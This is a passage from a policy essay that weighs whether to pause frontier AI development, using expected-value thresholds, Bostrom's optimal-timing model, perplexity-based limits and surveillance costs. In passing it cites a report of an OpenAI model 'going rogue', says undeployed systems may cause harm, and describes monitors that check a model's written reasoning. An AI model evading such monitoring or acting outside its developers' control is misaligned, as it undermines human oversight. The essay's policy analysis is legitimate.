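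Moderate confidence in both beliefs may not be enough to reject a pause, because the two are not independent. If AGI does arrive within ten years, LLMs probably contributed to it, since no other approach is as far along. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure that AGI is far off and 60 percent sure that LLMs don't bring it closer. If the two questions were independent, q would be 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percent, just below the lower threshold. But the same person might put the chance that LLMs bring AGI closer at 80 percent if AGI is near and 23 percent if it is far. The overall chance is still 40 percent, but q is now 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent, well above the lower threshold. An opponent who relies on both beliefs should ask how likely LLMs are to matter if AGI comes soon.

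For comparison, Erdil's 10 to 20 percent for a research feedback loop within three years lies on both sides of the 14 percent threshold.

### What a pause is worth

B1 depends heavily on what researchers could do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the model, each step to a stronger system carries a risk, and so does each month that a system stays in use. A pause removes the first risk while it lasts, but not the second. If the lab uses all its chips to serve customers during the pause, as in one option listed by the AI Futures Project, safety research makes no progress while the existing systems remain dangerous. The pause is useful in this model only if the lab moves the freed chips to safety research and that research is productive.

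Gan's numerical scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and uses the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A lab can reduce this to 8 percent by first devoting itself to safety and then repeating its normal development up to a year late, even if safety research is considerably less productive than the project thinks. If B1 were this 67-percentage-point reduction, the expensive pause would be worthwhile even at a q of less than 2 percent. However, the AI Futures Project is unusually worried about AI, and as Gan stresses, nobody knows how productive safety research is.

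At the other extreme, someone like LeCun thinks people can easily control AI, so a pause would achieve almost nothing even if AGI is near. If B1 is smaller than C and B0 is no larger than B1, a pause is never worthwhile. That person can reject a pause without holding either of the two beliefs.

B0 could be negative for two reasons. If AGI will come from another approach, a pause may push researchers towards that approach, which would make the delay ratio negative. If LLMs lead to AGI slowly, a pause delays whatever protection AGI might bring against other dangers. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk of human extinction or permanent collapse only if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of other risks, such as engineered pathogens.

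But B0 could be positive, because a pause would hold back models that can do serious damage without being AGI. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports an MIT survey of 272 experts on 24 categories of AI risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome before 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of the categories. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe was $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than human extinction, and a pause would prevent only the part of this harm that comes from models not yet trained. Still, if B0 alone is larger than C, a pause is worthwhile even if q is zero.

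### Unnecessary now, or unnecessary ever?

A person whose q is too low today may have a much higher one in two years. In the autumn of 2023, a group of people who all considered AI dangerous debated a pause and found that they did not mean the same thing by it. Scott Alexander sorted their positions into five:

- **Simple pause:** companies stop for six months or somewhat longer, as the Future of Life Institute had asked. Nobody in the debate defended this, although many of them had signed the letter.
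- **Surgical pause:** companies continue until AI is about to become dangerous, and stop then. They use up their lead over less careful competitors at the moment when safety work achieves most.
- **Regulatory pause:** nobody trains stronger models until a regulator can approve them, much as drug regulators approve medicines.
- **Total stop:** nobody trains them until somebody has completely solved alignment, even if that takes centuries.
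- **No pause.**

Someone who believes that AGI is fifty years away has a good reason to reject a simple pause now, but that belief doesn't justify rejecting a surgical pause, which would begin only when the danger was close. Amodei rejects a pause, but he promises in the second part of his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out.

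### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates when a pause should come if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares the decision to heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence that works as intended would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everybody, launching it immediately gives people more expected years than never launching it when

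(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so for any x below about 97 percent. With a successful launch that added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also wait while safety research lowers x, but some of them die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and suppose that safety research reduces x at a constant proportional rate λ. Expected life is then longest if the launch takes place once x has fallen to

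x* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | none |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 3.9 years |

Bostrom finds that the longest worthwhile delays occur when safety research moves at a moderate speed, and most of those delays are under ten years. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

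His main result comes from a version in which the pace of safety research varies. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the real system, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to get to AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

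Bostrom can therefore reject a training pause today while assuming that AGI is near and that LLMs lead to it. But his result depends on ignoring future generations, whose existence a catastrophe would prevent. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk of such a catastrophe, but left it out for length. He also told readers in a discussion of the paper that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

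The plan also works only if a lab can hold an AGI for a year without it doing harm. After the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody can assume that an undeployed system is harmless. Gan's model gives a related reason not to leave everything to the end, which is that later safety research may be more productive but can't protect anyone from earlier systems.

### Choosing the moment

A late pause works only if people recognise the moment to stop. Developers could agree to stop at a measured level of ability rather than on a set date. Pachocki proposes this in his post on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*, he wants developers to commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well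 enough. Sam Altman supports the idea. The Free Press Journal gives a successor to today's monitors as an example of what might satisfy this condition. Today's monitors look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow the first.

thezvi quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because a large part of recent progress came from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on log-perplexity would catch a model that becomes better through better pretraining methods, which a limit on chips would miss. But thezvi also points out that scores from different labs are hard to compare, and that perplexity measures only pretraining. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have let through nearly three years of OpenAI's progress in reasoning. The "other measurements"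 would have to cover that.

Someone who believes that AGI is far off has little reason to oppose such a limit. If they are right, developers won't reach a well-chosen limit for decades, and until then it will hardly burden them. LLM sceptics have more reason to object. Byrnes expects LLMs to keep getting better at many things without approaching AGI, so he could expect them to cross any limit based on LLM scores and trigger a pause that does not delay AGI. To avoid this, the limit would have to be based on an ability that he thinks LLMs will never acquire.

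The AI Futures Project suggests limiting risk instead of ability. Outside assessors would stop a company from exceeding, for example, a 1 percent monthly chance of existential catastrophe. Risk is closer to what people care about, but much harder to measure.

A trigger is useless if nobody can act on it. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools that could "buy time to address emerging risks", according to Semafor. Anthropic had already said in June that the ability to slow global AI development would "likely be a good thing", To Vima reports. Such tools would include ways to count chips, inspect data centres and verify that a rival has stopped too.

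The threshold calculation shows why someone might fund these tools while opposing a pause. Take the expensive pause, with C = 1, and a q of 10 percent. Pausing now is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.1 − 1, or −0.89. Suppose instead that governments build the tools at a cost of 0.05 and pause only if evidence later shows that AGI is near and that LLMs are bringing it closer. There is a 10 percent chance that they will need the pause, which would then be worth 2 − 1, or 1. The plan is therefore worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.05, or 0.05, so preparing is worthwhile even though pausing now would be a bad mistake. If the evidence came in time in only half the cases where a pause was needed, the plan would break even. Waiting for proof is therefore a poor plan if AI research speeds up so fast that the proof comes a month before the danger.

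### Slowing only the research

Amodei's latest proposal targets the use of AI to speed up AI research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and wants legislation to include such limits. Anthropic can keep training models during the wait, and its researchers can still use the previous model. As described, the rule covers only work on capabilities, so safety researchers could apparently use the new model from the first day.

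Figures given earlier allow a rough estimate of the effect. Frontier models gain about 15 points a year on the Epoch index, and each point may have made Anthropic's staff 9 percent more productive, or 4 percent if they exaggerated their gains. A waiting period keeps researchers a few points behind the best model. The table includes the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project offers as another option.

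| Waiting period | Points behind | Loss of research speed at 9 percent a point | At 4 percent a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 | 5 percent | 2 percent |
| 60 days | 2.5 | 19 percent | 10 percent |
| 90 days | 3.7 | 27 percent | 15 percent |
| nine months | 11 | 62 percent | 39 percent |

These figures are probably too high, because a shortage of chips also limits research and a waiting period does not change that. A two-week wait would barely slow Anthropic down today. It would matter more if AI began making better versions of itself within days, since each new model would have to wait before working on the next.

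Someone who is sure that LLMs give researchers no help should consider the rule harmless and pointless. An LLM sceptic who accepts that the models are good research assistants might prefer it to a training pause, because it restricts the only way they think LLMs bring AGI closer. Enforcing it could be harder than limiting the size of training runs, because an inspector would have to know which model each researcher was using. A law would also need to cover customers, or a rival lab could buy access to the new model and use it immediately.

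### Opposing a pause without either belief

At a conference in New York on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Labs could still sell access to their existing models, and would use the pause to make them more secure and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

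Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing this would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". He had also said that today's models already count as AGI, so he holds neither of the two beliefs and still opposes a pause.

A longer pause needs more surveillance. A frontier run currently takes many thousands of chips in a large data centre, which inspectors can find without watching private citizens. But chips get cheaper. If their price for a given performance halves every 2.5 years, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost $250 million in five years. If better methods also halve the necessary computation every nine months, which is one estimate for image recognition, the run will cost about $2.5 million. Far more people could then afford it, and governments would have to watch far more places.

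In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that this would eventually require a worldwide police state. He also doubted that a temporary pause would stay temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Other moratoriums ended quickly, including a 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms. Barnett expected AI to follow the German example, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, and because a longer pause would lead to a larger jump in capabilities when it ended. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

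The threshold calculation can include his worry. Suppose that a pause with C = 0.2 has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, and that permanently losing the benefits of AI would be as bad as an eight-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe. This adds 0.1 × 8, or 0.8, to C, bringing it to 1 and raising the threshold from 14 to 52 percent.

One reader of the debate replied that most advocates want a pause only until proper regulation exists. The reader added that controls on nuclear technology delayed North Korea's bomb by decades without a police state, and that a similar delay would give people a long time to work on alignment. That reply is fair for the first decade or two, but companies and governments can profit far more from AI than from a bomb, so more of them would try to evade the controls. Barnett agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe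 if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he saw no firm evidence that it was, partly because GPT-4 behaved so well.
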